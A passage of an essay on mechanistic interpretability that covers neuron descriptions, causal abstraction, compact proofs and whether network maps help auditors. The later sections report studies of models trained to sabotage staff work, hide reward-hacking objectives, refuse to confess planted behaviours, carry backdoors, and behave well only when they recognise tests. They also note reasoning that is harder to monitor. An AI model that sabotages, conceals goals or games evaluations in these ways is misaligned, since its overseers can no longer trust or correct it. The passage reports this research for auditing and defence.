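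- Using the descriptions, models wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure overstates how accurate the descriptions are, because a model told only that a neuron is about Colorado will do well at separating passages that activate it from random text, which is rarely about Colorado. A harder test would use passages about Colorado that do not activate the neuron. The written texts show that the descriptions capture what activates a neuron most, but not everything that activates it.

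The simulation is more demanding, because the network recovers only if the description gives roughly the right activation at each token. It is also closer to what Creel asks for, since it tests a neuron's effect on the program. But it covers only strong activations of one neuron at a time and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

### A neuron that adds "John"

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active for two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John", although it looks polysemantic when judged by what activates it. An automatic description of the texts that activate the neuron does not mention this name.

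Shone and Dunlap, who work at Anthropic, answer three common objections to using neurons as units by distinguishing what activates a neuron from what it adds. The first objection is that a neuron responds to unrelated things. The second is that a network represents a concept differently from layer to layer, so describing a neuron in one layer would not help with the next. The third is that facts are spread over many neurons.

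They read a neuron's output vector with the J-lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced this method to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. The "J" stands for Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. The J-lens averages these tables over many positions in text to get one fixed translation from a layer's activations to words. It translates the output vector of the neuron above as "John".

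With this method, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. To test the objection about layers, they moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. They partly agree with the objection about facts. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

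The 1% is a share of sampled cases, not of neurons, and it concerns only outputs, so it does not contradict the older observation that many neurons are active on several kinds of text. A good map needs to cover both inputs and outputs. "Adds John" describes the neuron's effect on the rest of the network, but predicting when it will have that effect also requires knowing about passwords, Gospels and perhaps many other subjects. Describing the neuron as active when "John" would be a good next word gives its purpose, but not how the gate and the up value detect such different occasions.

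Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions in a text add enough noise to corrupt the J-lens's average. They have developed a version that mostly discards those positions. The lens also seems best suited to neurons that help the model choose words, because it translates into words. A neuron that helps track how many brackets are open, for example, might do something important that no single word describes.

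### How much is left out

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) is the most detailed reply to the Goodfire paper. It addresses that paper's first result, that a model can do without most of its activations. It measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep per token to limit the rise in their prediction error to 2.9%, the same as in the Goodfire test. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it needs about 20 times as many per token.

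| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

For anyone who wants to read a map, the number of neurons matters more than the share. At one second per neuron, a person would take 79 hours to go through the neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a single token.

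Goodfire's 7.8% figure also depends on which neurons are counted. Its model has a shared expert that processes every token, and the researchers left this expert untouched. If the shared expert's neurons are included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together, instead of keeping a fixed number per layer, lowers that share to 12%.

inneratom-ai also found that the router can make neurons look more specialised than they are. An expert's neurons see only the tokens that the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective when an ordinary clustering method had sorted the tokens instead. This may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, and inneratom-ai has not yet tested it there.

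A 2.9% loss may not be small. In an exchange about autoencoders, Bushnaq (2024, *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*) warned that a description could miss half or even 90% of a model's features and still raise the model's error only slightly. Leo Gao, who later led OpenAI's study of weight-sparse transformers, broadly agreed and said that the usual way of reporting recovered performance gives "misleadingly big numbers". Both preferred to convert the rise in error into how much less training would produce an equally bad model. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also thought the warning was right but said that this conversion is hard to do well.

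A model can lose an ability with little change in its average error. Suppose the average error is 2 and pruning ruins a skill that matters for one token in a thousand, adding 5 to the error on those tokens. The average rises by only 0.005, or 0.25%. In the parameter-decomposition study, a rise of about 4.8% left a small language model no better than it had been after 27% of its training compute. The equivalent share of compute would be different for Goodfire's much larger model, but a rise of 2.9% may be a larger loss than it looks.

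The choice of text matters for the same reason. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that people want interpretability mainly because models can behave badly in unexpected situations, so a method should be shown to work on unusual text. Its suggestions include attempts to bypass a model's safety training, nonsense, strange tokens that cause odd behaviour, system prompts, and puzzles whose rules the model has to learn from the prompt. One simple test would be whether a reader learns more from an explanation of the model's behaviour than from the prompt.

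This is a fair demand, and the risk is greatest for descriptions based on strong activations. A neuron that looks like a Colorado neuron on ordinary web pages might have another function in a jailbreak. If jailbreak prompts are rare in the sample, that function could be missing from the neuron's modes. Good scores on ordinary text would not reveal the omission, though the reply does not show that it happens.

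Other critics doubted the larger message of Cammarata's essay. According to *Media Monitor*, Christopher Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and objected that the essay would give outsiders unrealistic ideas about the field. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the outlook for interpretability.

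Potts's first complaint is weaker now that the Goodfire and Anthropic papers of November 2026 have tested parts of the hunch. Hilton's 0.01% is hard to check, because there is no agreed unit for understanding. His figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, since Cammarata counts the neurons whose function a person can name, while Hilton is talking about how models work. A thousand neurons need a thousand descriptions, but almost 500,000 pairs of those neurons might interact.

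### Describing the parts and explaining the whole

The 2026 studies make a good case that people can describe many more neurons than researchers had thought. But a complete set of descriptions might still not explain a network, just as someone could know what every gate in an adder does without knowing that the circuit adds.

Sometimes the important quantity is spread over several units, like the count that the extra layer of the exclusive-or network split between two neurons. *Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata considers the importance of combinations of neurons an open question and thinks some readers have taken his claims too far.

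Two large interpretability teams have made complete explanations a lower priority. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Anthropic's team has shifted from mainly seeking a full understanding of networks through their components to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. These changes are weak evidence that complete maps are impossible, because Anthropic's reasons include an urgent need to investigate misbehaviour in current models, which would be a reason to change priorities either way.

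The neuron for naming capitals and the neuron that adds "John" have jobs that a person can state in a few words, and a researcher can predict roughly what changing their activations will do. Size and simplicity therefore do not by themselves make neurons bad units. This makes Creel's objection look weaker in one respect, because she had assumed that a map of tiny, simple units would tell a person little.

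The objection about numbers still holds, since no one can follow 286,000 neurons per token. The worry that there is no shorter account of what the neurons do together also mostly holds. The six groups in the Dallas circuit provide a shorter account, but they cover only one kind of question, and a person had to select the neurons in them. Arora and colleagues say that researchers still need principled ways to group neurons and better automatic descriptions of the groups.

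There has been more progress on neurons' contributions. RelP scores each neuron for a particular input, and the modes in the Goodfire study show which contributions recur across inputs. But when many neurons support the same fact, ablating one may change nothing, just as turning off one input to the OR perceptron changes nothing when both are on. Shone and Dunlap's results suggest that this is normal for facts in a language model, so a neuron's contribution will often depend on the activations of many others.

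The remaining objection was that a person could have the whole map and still not know why the network gets things right. The neurons do explain the answer "Austin", because the model goes from Dallas to Texas and then to the capital of Texas. Explaining why the same model can also finish a proof or translate a poem would require finding the relevant groups of neurons for those tasks and working out what happens where the groups overlap.

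## Whether a network has one correct map

Researchers have mapped networks using circuits, features, single neurons and pieces of weight matrices, and the maps do not always agree. Ablation tests on a network for modular addition were consistent with two different accounts of one of its steps, and autoencoders that differed only in their random seeds learned different features. If several conflicting maps of one network can pass the usual tests, it is unclear which one a person would have to know to have structural transparency.

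### Matching interventions

Many researchers judge maps by causal abstraction. The idea is that a network carries out an algorithm if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching neurons in the network. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, make this precise with an alignment, which gives each variable its own group of neurons and translates the group's activations into values of the variable. Neurons that match no variable go into a leftover group. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if this equation holds for every intervention the alignment covers:

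translation of (network's state after an intervention) = algorithm's state after the matching intervention

The alignment maps each variable in an explanation to the part of the network that represents it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself show which part that is.

Researchers usually intervene by running the network on one input but swapping in the activations some neurons would have on another input. They make the same swap in the algorithm and check whether the outputs match. The share of swaps that give matching outputs is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

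Network A, the counting network for exclusive-or, shows how this works. Its first hidden neuron, h1, holds the number of inputs that are on, h2 holds any excess over one, and the output is h1 − 2·h2. Suppose someone proposes a different algorithm, "either but not both", with one variable for "at least one input is on" and another for "both are on". We can match the first variable to h1 (true if h1 is at least 1) and the second to h2 (true if h2 is 1), and read any output above 0.5 as a 1. Swaps can produce six combinations of activations:

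| h1 | h2 | Network's output | Read as | "Either but not both" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The match is perfect, even for the three combinations that never occur in an ordinary run. But the counting algorithm also matches perfectly, and it predicts the exact outputs, such as 2 and −2. Network A therefore has at least two correct maps. They do not conflict, because the count determines whether at least one input is on.

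The test does rule out some algorithms. Network A cannot be comparing its inputs, as network B does, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same hidden activations in A.

A map can pass the test without being useful to a person. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself, so the complete list of neurons that Creel found inadequate would pass perfectly. Geiger and colleagues, citing Creel, say that such low-level explanations are typically not transparent to people.

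### Counting the maps of a small network

Méloux and colleagues counted the different explanations that fit one network, which they trained on exclusive-or. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to check every possible circuit. They called a circuit perfect if it still computed exclusive-or after they removed the rest of the network, and they found 85 perfect circuits. They then looked for ways to label each perfect circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found 45,543 consistent sets of labels in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

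They also reversed the order, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places where each could be. Both algorithms passed every swap, and the search found a combined total of 159 perfect alignments with the network.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. No network had exactly one labelled circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal alignment. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

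These results assume that every variable is either true or false and that every neuron acts as a logic gate. This makes some of the explanations look more different than they are. In another exclusive-or network, one neuron could be a NAND gate (true unless both inputs are on) or a NOR gate (true only if both are off), depending on whether the cut-off was −0.003 or 0.321. Both labels fit because the neuron's activation is lowest when both inputs are on, higher when one is on and highest when neither is. If the variable could take three values, it could represent the number of inputs that are off, and we would not have to choose between the gates.

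The network also runs all 85 circuits together, though each can do the job alone, so they are not rival accounts of the whole network. A full explanation would include all of them, just as an explanation of how a twin-engine aeroplane flies would include both engines, even if it can fly on either one.

Even so, some of the disagreement remains. For the network with the NAND or NOR neuron, Méloux and colleagues tested 56 logical formulas for exclusive-or. Swaps ruled out 52, a good result for the test, but four passed. Anyone asking how this network carries out "the" algorithm would have to say which of the four they meant or explain why the difference did not matter.

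### Mappings that do the work themselves

The alignment for network A used simple cut-offs on single neurons. In larger networks, a variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers often train a mapping that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap some coordinates between inputs, then convert the result back into activations. The mapping is usually a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require it to be.

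Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if researchers may use any reversible mapping, every algorithm for a task fits every network that does the task. The theorem covers swaps between actual inputs and has five assumptions:

- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as it is for strings of text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
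- In every layer, some set of activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network's neurons can be grouped in an order that matches the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network does the task correctly.

The second and third assumptions explain why the theorem holds. If every input produces different activations, a flexible enough mapping can recover the input from them and compute the value the algorithm's variable should have. After a swap, it can produce activations that make the network output the answer the algorithm requires. The mapping then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

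The theorem does not apply to Network A, which violates the second assumption by giving (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same hidden activations. It probably does apply to language models. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random starting weights almost surely satisfy that assumption, if one ignores numerical rounding.

They also trained such mappings on language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, using sentences like the one in which John gives a drink to Mary. Their candidate algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. With flexible mappings, the algorithm fitted the two smallest models less well after full training. But it fitted models of every size perfectly when their weights were still random and they could not do the task, so a perfect score with a mapping this flexible is no evidence that a network carries out the algorithm.

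Philosophers had a similar argument earlier about physical systems. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe early proposals that a system carries out a computation if some mapping links its states to the computation's states. "Triviality arguments" persuaded many philosophers that this condition was too easy to meet. Chalmers replied that the system must also have separate parts whose causal relations match those of the computation.

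That reply depends on what counts as a part. Suppose a circuit has two pairs of switches and must output 1 if both pairs match or neither does. The first design checks each pair separately and compares the results. The second checks the first pair but computes the final answer directly from all four switches, with no separate part for the second pair. Geiger, Harding and Icard show that the second design can be translated exactly into the first by defining a new variable that is 1 when the first pair's check and the final answer agree. This variable always equals the missing check on the second pair. An engineer looking for a component to replace would still want to know which design the circuit uses.

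### Simpler mappings and new cases

The 2025 theorem doesn't apply if researchers allow only rotations or other linear mappings. This restriction fits the common view that networks store information as directions in activation space, although there is growing evidence that they store some information in other ways. In the experiment with names, rotations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy during training roughly followed the model's own.

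Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that even this restriction is not safe. In a simplified version of their example, one number in a language model is −3 when a sentence's subject is a man and 3 when it is a woman. No other part of the model reads this number. A second number makes the model write "is" when it is negative and "are" when it is positive. For both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter", the second number is −1, so the model writes "is".

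A rotation by 45 degrees replaces the two numbers with their sum and their difference, apart from scale. These are −4 and −2 for the man, and 2 and 4 for the woman. If a researcher puts the woman's sum into the man's sentence, the new sum is 2 and the difference is still −2. Converting back to the original numbers gives 0 for gender and 2 for the verb, so the model writes "are". The model never uses gender to decide whether the verb is plural, but this swap makes it look as if it does.

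Running the model normally would reveal the mistake here, because it writes "is" after "The woman next to the counter". The weights would reveal it too, since nothing in the network uses the gender number, which favours maps that include the network's own connections. But real models rarely have a neuron so clearly unused, and Sutter, Yao and colleagues found similar false features in tests of syntactic agreement and two-digit addition, using linear mappings slightly more flexible than rotations.

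Another reply is to require a mapping to work on new cases. Geiger, Harding and Icard think generalisation and prediction are the best way to approach the whole question. The flexible mappings from the experiment with names worked on new sentences with familiar names, but did badly when the names were not in the training set. A mapping that has memorised how to handle particular names is a poor guide to how the network works. But the gender example would pass this test, because the swap works for any man and any woman.

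Simplicity also helps. An eight-layer mapping fitted the 410-million-parameter model at every stage of training, while mappings with one or two layers fitted it perfectly only later. The complexity of the mapping needed may therefore indicate how much of the computation the network does itself. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much extra complexity a given gain in accuracy justifies. Méloux and colleagues have a similar doubt about choosing the smallest circuit, since it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation because it has one more neuron.

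They also consider accepting several explanations, provided that each allows people to predict or control the network. Physicists do something like this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but predict the same experimental results. This is reasonable when the explanations make the same predictions, but less so when they have only passed the same limited test.

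### Explanations inside networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that all these maps of a network have a single target, which they call the "ur-explanation". In their view, a network that generalises contains this implicit explanation of its own behaviour, made up of its internal computations and the representations they work on. They count a researcher's account as explanatorily faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation.

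A behaviourally faithful account of a network only has to give the same outputs as the network. An explanatorily faithful account must also give intermediate values that closely match the network's activations at each layer. On the four binary inputs, an account of network B would be behaviourally faithful to network A, but its intermediate values would not match A's activations.

This distinction explains how many imperfect maps could exist even if there were one correct target, but it does not solve the problem of mappings. If we double network A's h2 and halve its output weight, the neuron holds the excess in half-units. It is still correct to say that the neuron holds the excess, but only with a conversion from the excess to the activation. We then have to ask again which conversions to allow.

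The ur-explanation might also be too long for anyone to understand. The full list of weights reproduces every activation exactly, so no explanation could satisfy the definition of faithfulness better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations that compress what they explain. They acknowledge that the success of mechanistic interpretability depends on the "Principle of Explanatory Optimism", the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise. Creel's objection is largely a doubt about that conjecture.

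### Proofs as a measure of understanding

Compact proofs let researchers compare maps without first deciding which is correct. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measure how much an explanation helps prove that a network performs well. A good explanation should allow a short proof that guarantees nearly all of the network's true accuracy.

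Researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The models have one attention head and no layers of ordinary neurons, and on average they are right 99.92% of the time. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower whole number and copies what it attends to, so the model usually outputs the largest number.

One can prove a model's accuracy without understanding the model by running it on all 16,777,216 possible inputs. Shorter proofs use facts about how the model works. For example, to cover the input 50, 3, 7, 20, one can check simpler inputs that contain 50, the final 20, and only one of the other two numbers. If the model gets all of these right, it must also get the original right. The shortest proofs also use the fact that attention to a number rises steadily with its size. A proof must assume the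 worst case for anything its explanation of the model leaves out.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Treat attention, copying and the direct path from input to output separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern in attention | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without using the fact that some parts hardly vary | 2 million | 34.9% |

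The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. The last two rows show that using more knowledge of the model can double the guarantee for proofs of about the same length. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of building a proof and found that shorter proofs generally required more understanding. They also found suggestive evidence that more faithful explanations give better guarantees.

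A false explanation can at worst produce a useless guarantee, not a false one, because the proof has to hold for the actual weights. This is an advantage over swaps with a trained mapping, where a false explanation can score 100%. The method also gives a way to measure two of the requirements for a map, since a long proof suggests that the explanation is hard to manage and a weak guarantee suggests that it leaves too much out.

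The method does not pick out a single best map, because it does not determine whether a 95% guarantee from 34 million operations is better than a 70% guarantee from two million, and two different explanations might do equally well. A proof about accuracy also covers only the network's outputs.

A bigger obstacle is that the bounds on small unexplained errors add up. Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way. Their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too high, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not build up in practice. If so, some facts about why a network works may have no compact description, as Creel feared.

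Two of the coauthors, Yip and Agrawal, later used similar proofs for a layer of neurons in their study of modular addition. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion paper by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, recommends compact proofs for scoring the accuracy and simplicity of mechanistic explanations from any source. It also cites further work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025).

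### When a single map matters

Creel's definition of structural transparency does not require a unique description, and it would be odd if it did. A programmer can explain a sorting program by going through its loops or by following one item through the list, and both explanations can be right. Similarly, a person who knew the counting map or the "either but not both" map of network A would know something true about how the network works, though the counting map is more detailed.

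Structural transparency requires the map to be correct, so conflicts between maps matter when they lead to incompatible predictions. If h1 is 2 and h2 is 0, the counting map predicts an output of 2 and the other map predicts only that the output will be above 0.5, so the two predictions are compatible. If one map predicted 2 and another predicted 0, at least one would be wrong, and a single experiment could show which.

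Uniqueness matters most for claims about what a network needs or does not do. Finding one of the 85 circuits shows that the circuit can compute exclusive-or, but not that the network would fail without it, because another circuit might still compute the same function. Similarly, unless a map of a language model covered every route by which gender could affect the output, finding no use of gender in the map would not show that the model does not use it.

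## Whether the maps help people find faults

Creel values transparency because it helps people explain a program's results and find its faults. A good map of a network should therefore help people find faults they would otherwise miss. People can find some faults without a map, as the DeepDream researchers did when they discovered that their network associated dumbbells with arms, so a map helps only if people who have it do better than people who don't.

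### Known faults and simpler tools

To make this comparison, researchers need a model with a known fault, and the surest way to get one is to train the fault in. Anthropic, for example, trained three models to do things like delete data or break code when its own staff used them, though they generally behaved normally elsewhere. Investigators who don't know the fault then look for it, some with the map and some with only simpler tools.

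Suppose 15 of 20 investigators with a map find the fault, and 14 of 20 who can only chat with the model also find it. The map made almost no difference, even though three quarters of the investigators who had it succeeded.

A quicker version of the test needs no investigators. Researchers build two detectors for a known problem, one from the map and one from a linear probe, and compare their mistakes. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a layer's activations, with weights fitted to labelled examples. Researchers can build one without knowing what any neuron or feature does.

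### Harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of this kind in March 2025, after the team had spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders. They tried to use the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a chat model, to detect prompts in which a user wants to do harm.

The detectors learned from 4,046 prompts. The harmful ones came from HarmBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, both public collections. The researchers added jailbreaks, text meant to get around a model's refusals, to some of the harmful prompts. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for instance by asking only for a word count. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with different jailbreaks and different innocent requests, such as repeating the text in capitals.

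They expected features to do well on these new prompts. A linear probe uses every number in a layer, so it can pick up accidental differences between two collections of text. A detector limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to do so.

The linear probe instead outperformed the autoencoder's features. The researchers scored each detector by how often it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The probe scored 1.0 on prompts like those it had learned from and about 0.999 on the new ones. The best single feature could not fit even the training prompts. Around 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

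Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's copy of the activations. On the new prompts, it scored 0.048 lower than a probe on the real activations, so it would rank about one pair in 20 wrongly instead of one in a thousand. This is direct evidence of a gap in coverage, because the copy had lost information about harm that the real activations contained.

The poor results with 20 features are harder to interpret. One explanation is that the autoencoder failed to learn the network's concepts. Another is that it learned them, but "harmful intent", as the people who labelled the prompts understood it, is not a simple combination of a few of them. Suppose a network detects 100 small clues to harm and has a separate feature for each. A perfect dictionary would list all 100, but a detector restricted to 20 features would miss most of the evidence. A linear probe could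 add up all 100 clues.

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, made a similar objection in an exchange about the results. He would not expect detectors built from a few features to generalise much better than ordinary probes, even if the autoencoder were perfect. He thinks the experiment tested whether detectors work better when they depend on only a few concepts, not whether the features are right.

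The features helped the researchers find a fault, though it was in their data. One of the features that best separated the two training collections responded to question marks. Alpaca contained questions, while every harmful example was an instruction, so a detector could have scored well by checking for question marks. The researchers removed such differences before the comparison, which presumably helped the linear probe too. They are not sure they would have noticed the problem with probes alone, but acknowledge that another group found similar problems by looking at the texts that a linear probe scored highest.

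The DeepMind team reduced its work on autoencoders after this and other disappointing results, including those from attempts to remove knowledge from models and to steer them. However, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines at steering.

### Hidden objectives

Detecting a known problem is easier than finding an unknown one. Anthropic tried the harder task in 2025 with an exercise called an auditing game. It trained a model to pursue a secret goal and had four teams of people look for what was wrong with it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) says the model had learned to exploit biases in reward models while concealing that it did so. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers during training. If it slightly overrated long answers, for example, a chatbot with this objective would pad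 its answers whether or not the user wanted that.

The DeepMind team's essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists extracting a hidden goal among the uses of autoencoders. However, Marks, who led the game, later said that a good baseline was semantic search, which searches the training text by meaning without examining the network. He concluded that training data is easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised. The game shows that features can help people find a hidden objective, but not that they were necessary, and four teams are too few to measure how much any one tool helped.

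*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made the comparison on a larger scale, with an AI agent as the investigator. Its 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B, each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. The agent can always chat with the model, and in most conditions it has one additional tool. It makes ten guesses at the end and succeeds if any is right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

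| Tool, in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion with many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations from another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not look inside the model. In the most successful one, a second AI model writes the openings of many different texts, the audited model continues them outside its usual chat format, and the agent reads the continuations. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of model.

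This is a poor result for feature dictionaries as people currently use them, but a limited test of a component map. The autoencoder tool ran the model on 50 general prompts and gave the agent the labels of the strongest features at each token, leaving out tokens whose features seemed to share no theme. The agent could not see how the features affected one another. A behaviour that appears only in conversations about a certain country might also be undetectable from general prompts.

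The agent may be partly at fault. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools could produce useful evidence that the agent then failed to use. It sometimes neglected the tool, could not tell signal from noise, or did not turn its findings into a hypothesis. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a more capable investigator might learn more from the same labels. But a map is less useful if only a very good reader can use it, and Creel's objection was partly about what a person can take in.

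The results depended heavily on how the researchers planted a behaviour. Some models had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. Among models with the weaker training against confession, tools that look inside the model raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for the document-trained models, but left it at about 34% for the others. One possible reason is that training on a narrow set of documents leaves unusually clear traces. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns more generally that nobody knows whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours will help as much with ones that arise naturally.

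The advantage of tools that only read outputs may also shrink. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. If models put less of their reasoning into words, investigators will have a greater need for methods that examine activations.

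### Neurons chosen by their labels

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) had a Claude agent or a simple similarity search choose neurons using descriptions of them, the passages that activate them most and the words they make more likely. They then used these neurons to detect harmful text, without further training or labelled examples.

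The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, and usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. When labels are plentiful, the trained classifier is therefore the better practical choice. The comparison with keyword search is more informative for judging a map, though, because the neurons were found through their descriptions and should have been poor detectors if those descriptions were wrong. A linear probe's success doesn't depend on correct descriptions, so it can detect harm perfectly without them.

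Shone and Dunlap also steered models by adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream. This worked about as well as steering methods that require training. The result supports the descriptions of how neurons affect the rest of the network, whereas the detection result mainly supports the descriptions of what activates them.

For auditing, they compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They tried this on three types of planted fault:

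- A backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears.
- Emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly much more widely.
- Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though they seem to have nothing to do with it.

The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. The researchers also built methods that could find these behaviours from the weights, and they found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had. Many labels in a map of the original model should therefore still apply after fine-tuning.

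This is better evidence for neurons as units than the AuditBench result is for autoencoder features, although the two studies used different models and tests. But an auditor who has both versions of a model can ignore the neurons that did not change, which is a considerable advantage. If a fault developed during the original training, there would be no version without the fault to compare against, and the auditor would need to understand the network itself better to find it.

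### Complete explanations or measurable tasks

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott say they think researchers should stop expecting complete explanations. They compare large networks to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. They also see a conflict between wanting a detailed description of a model whose weights take up terabytes and needing one short enough for a person to keep in mind, which is about a paragraph. If such a short explanation were possible, they say, the model itself could probably be much smaller.

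That last step does not follow, because a 32-bit adder has a very short description but still needs a stage for each digit. A paragraph is also too low a limit, because engineers routinely understand systems whose manuals are hundreds of pages long. They read the overview first and look up the details they need.

Their argument about rare cases is harder to answer. Much of a model's complexity may exist to handle situations that no simple rule covers, and a summary will leave those situations out. Dangerous mistakes are also likely there, so a map that describes typical behaviour well could be least reliable in the cases where people most need it.

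Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, that seemed responsible for one task, but those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In May 2025, Hendrycks and Hiscott called the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent". That judgement would be harder to defend now, because researchers have since used a circuit to predict a language model's mistakes with brackets, and the neuron studies of 2026 have been done.

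They recommend working from the top down, starting with patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty. This can be compatible with Creel's view, because a component map can have large units. Such patterns could be the parts of a map if researchers also worked out how the patterns affect one another, though they can use a pattern to make a model more honest without working that out.

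The DeepMind team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* is more moderate. It treats complete reverse engineering as one bet among several and proposes to judge it by success on measurable tasks. In the team's experience, making an autoencoder copy a model's activations more accurately had taught them little. Nobody knew how low the error needed to be, or what a slightly lower error would allow anyone to do.

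The essay's main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of bad behaviour in Anthropic's tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for test recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoder features worked no better. The researchers understood very little of what was happening in the model, but they learned that its perfect score was misleading.

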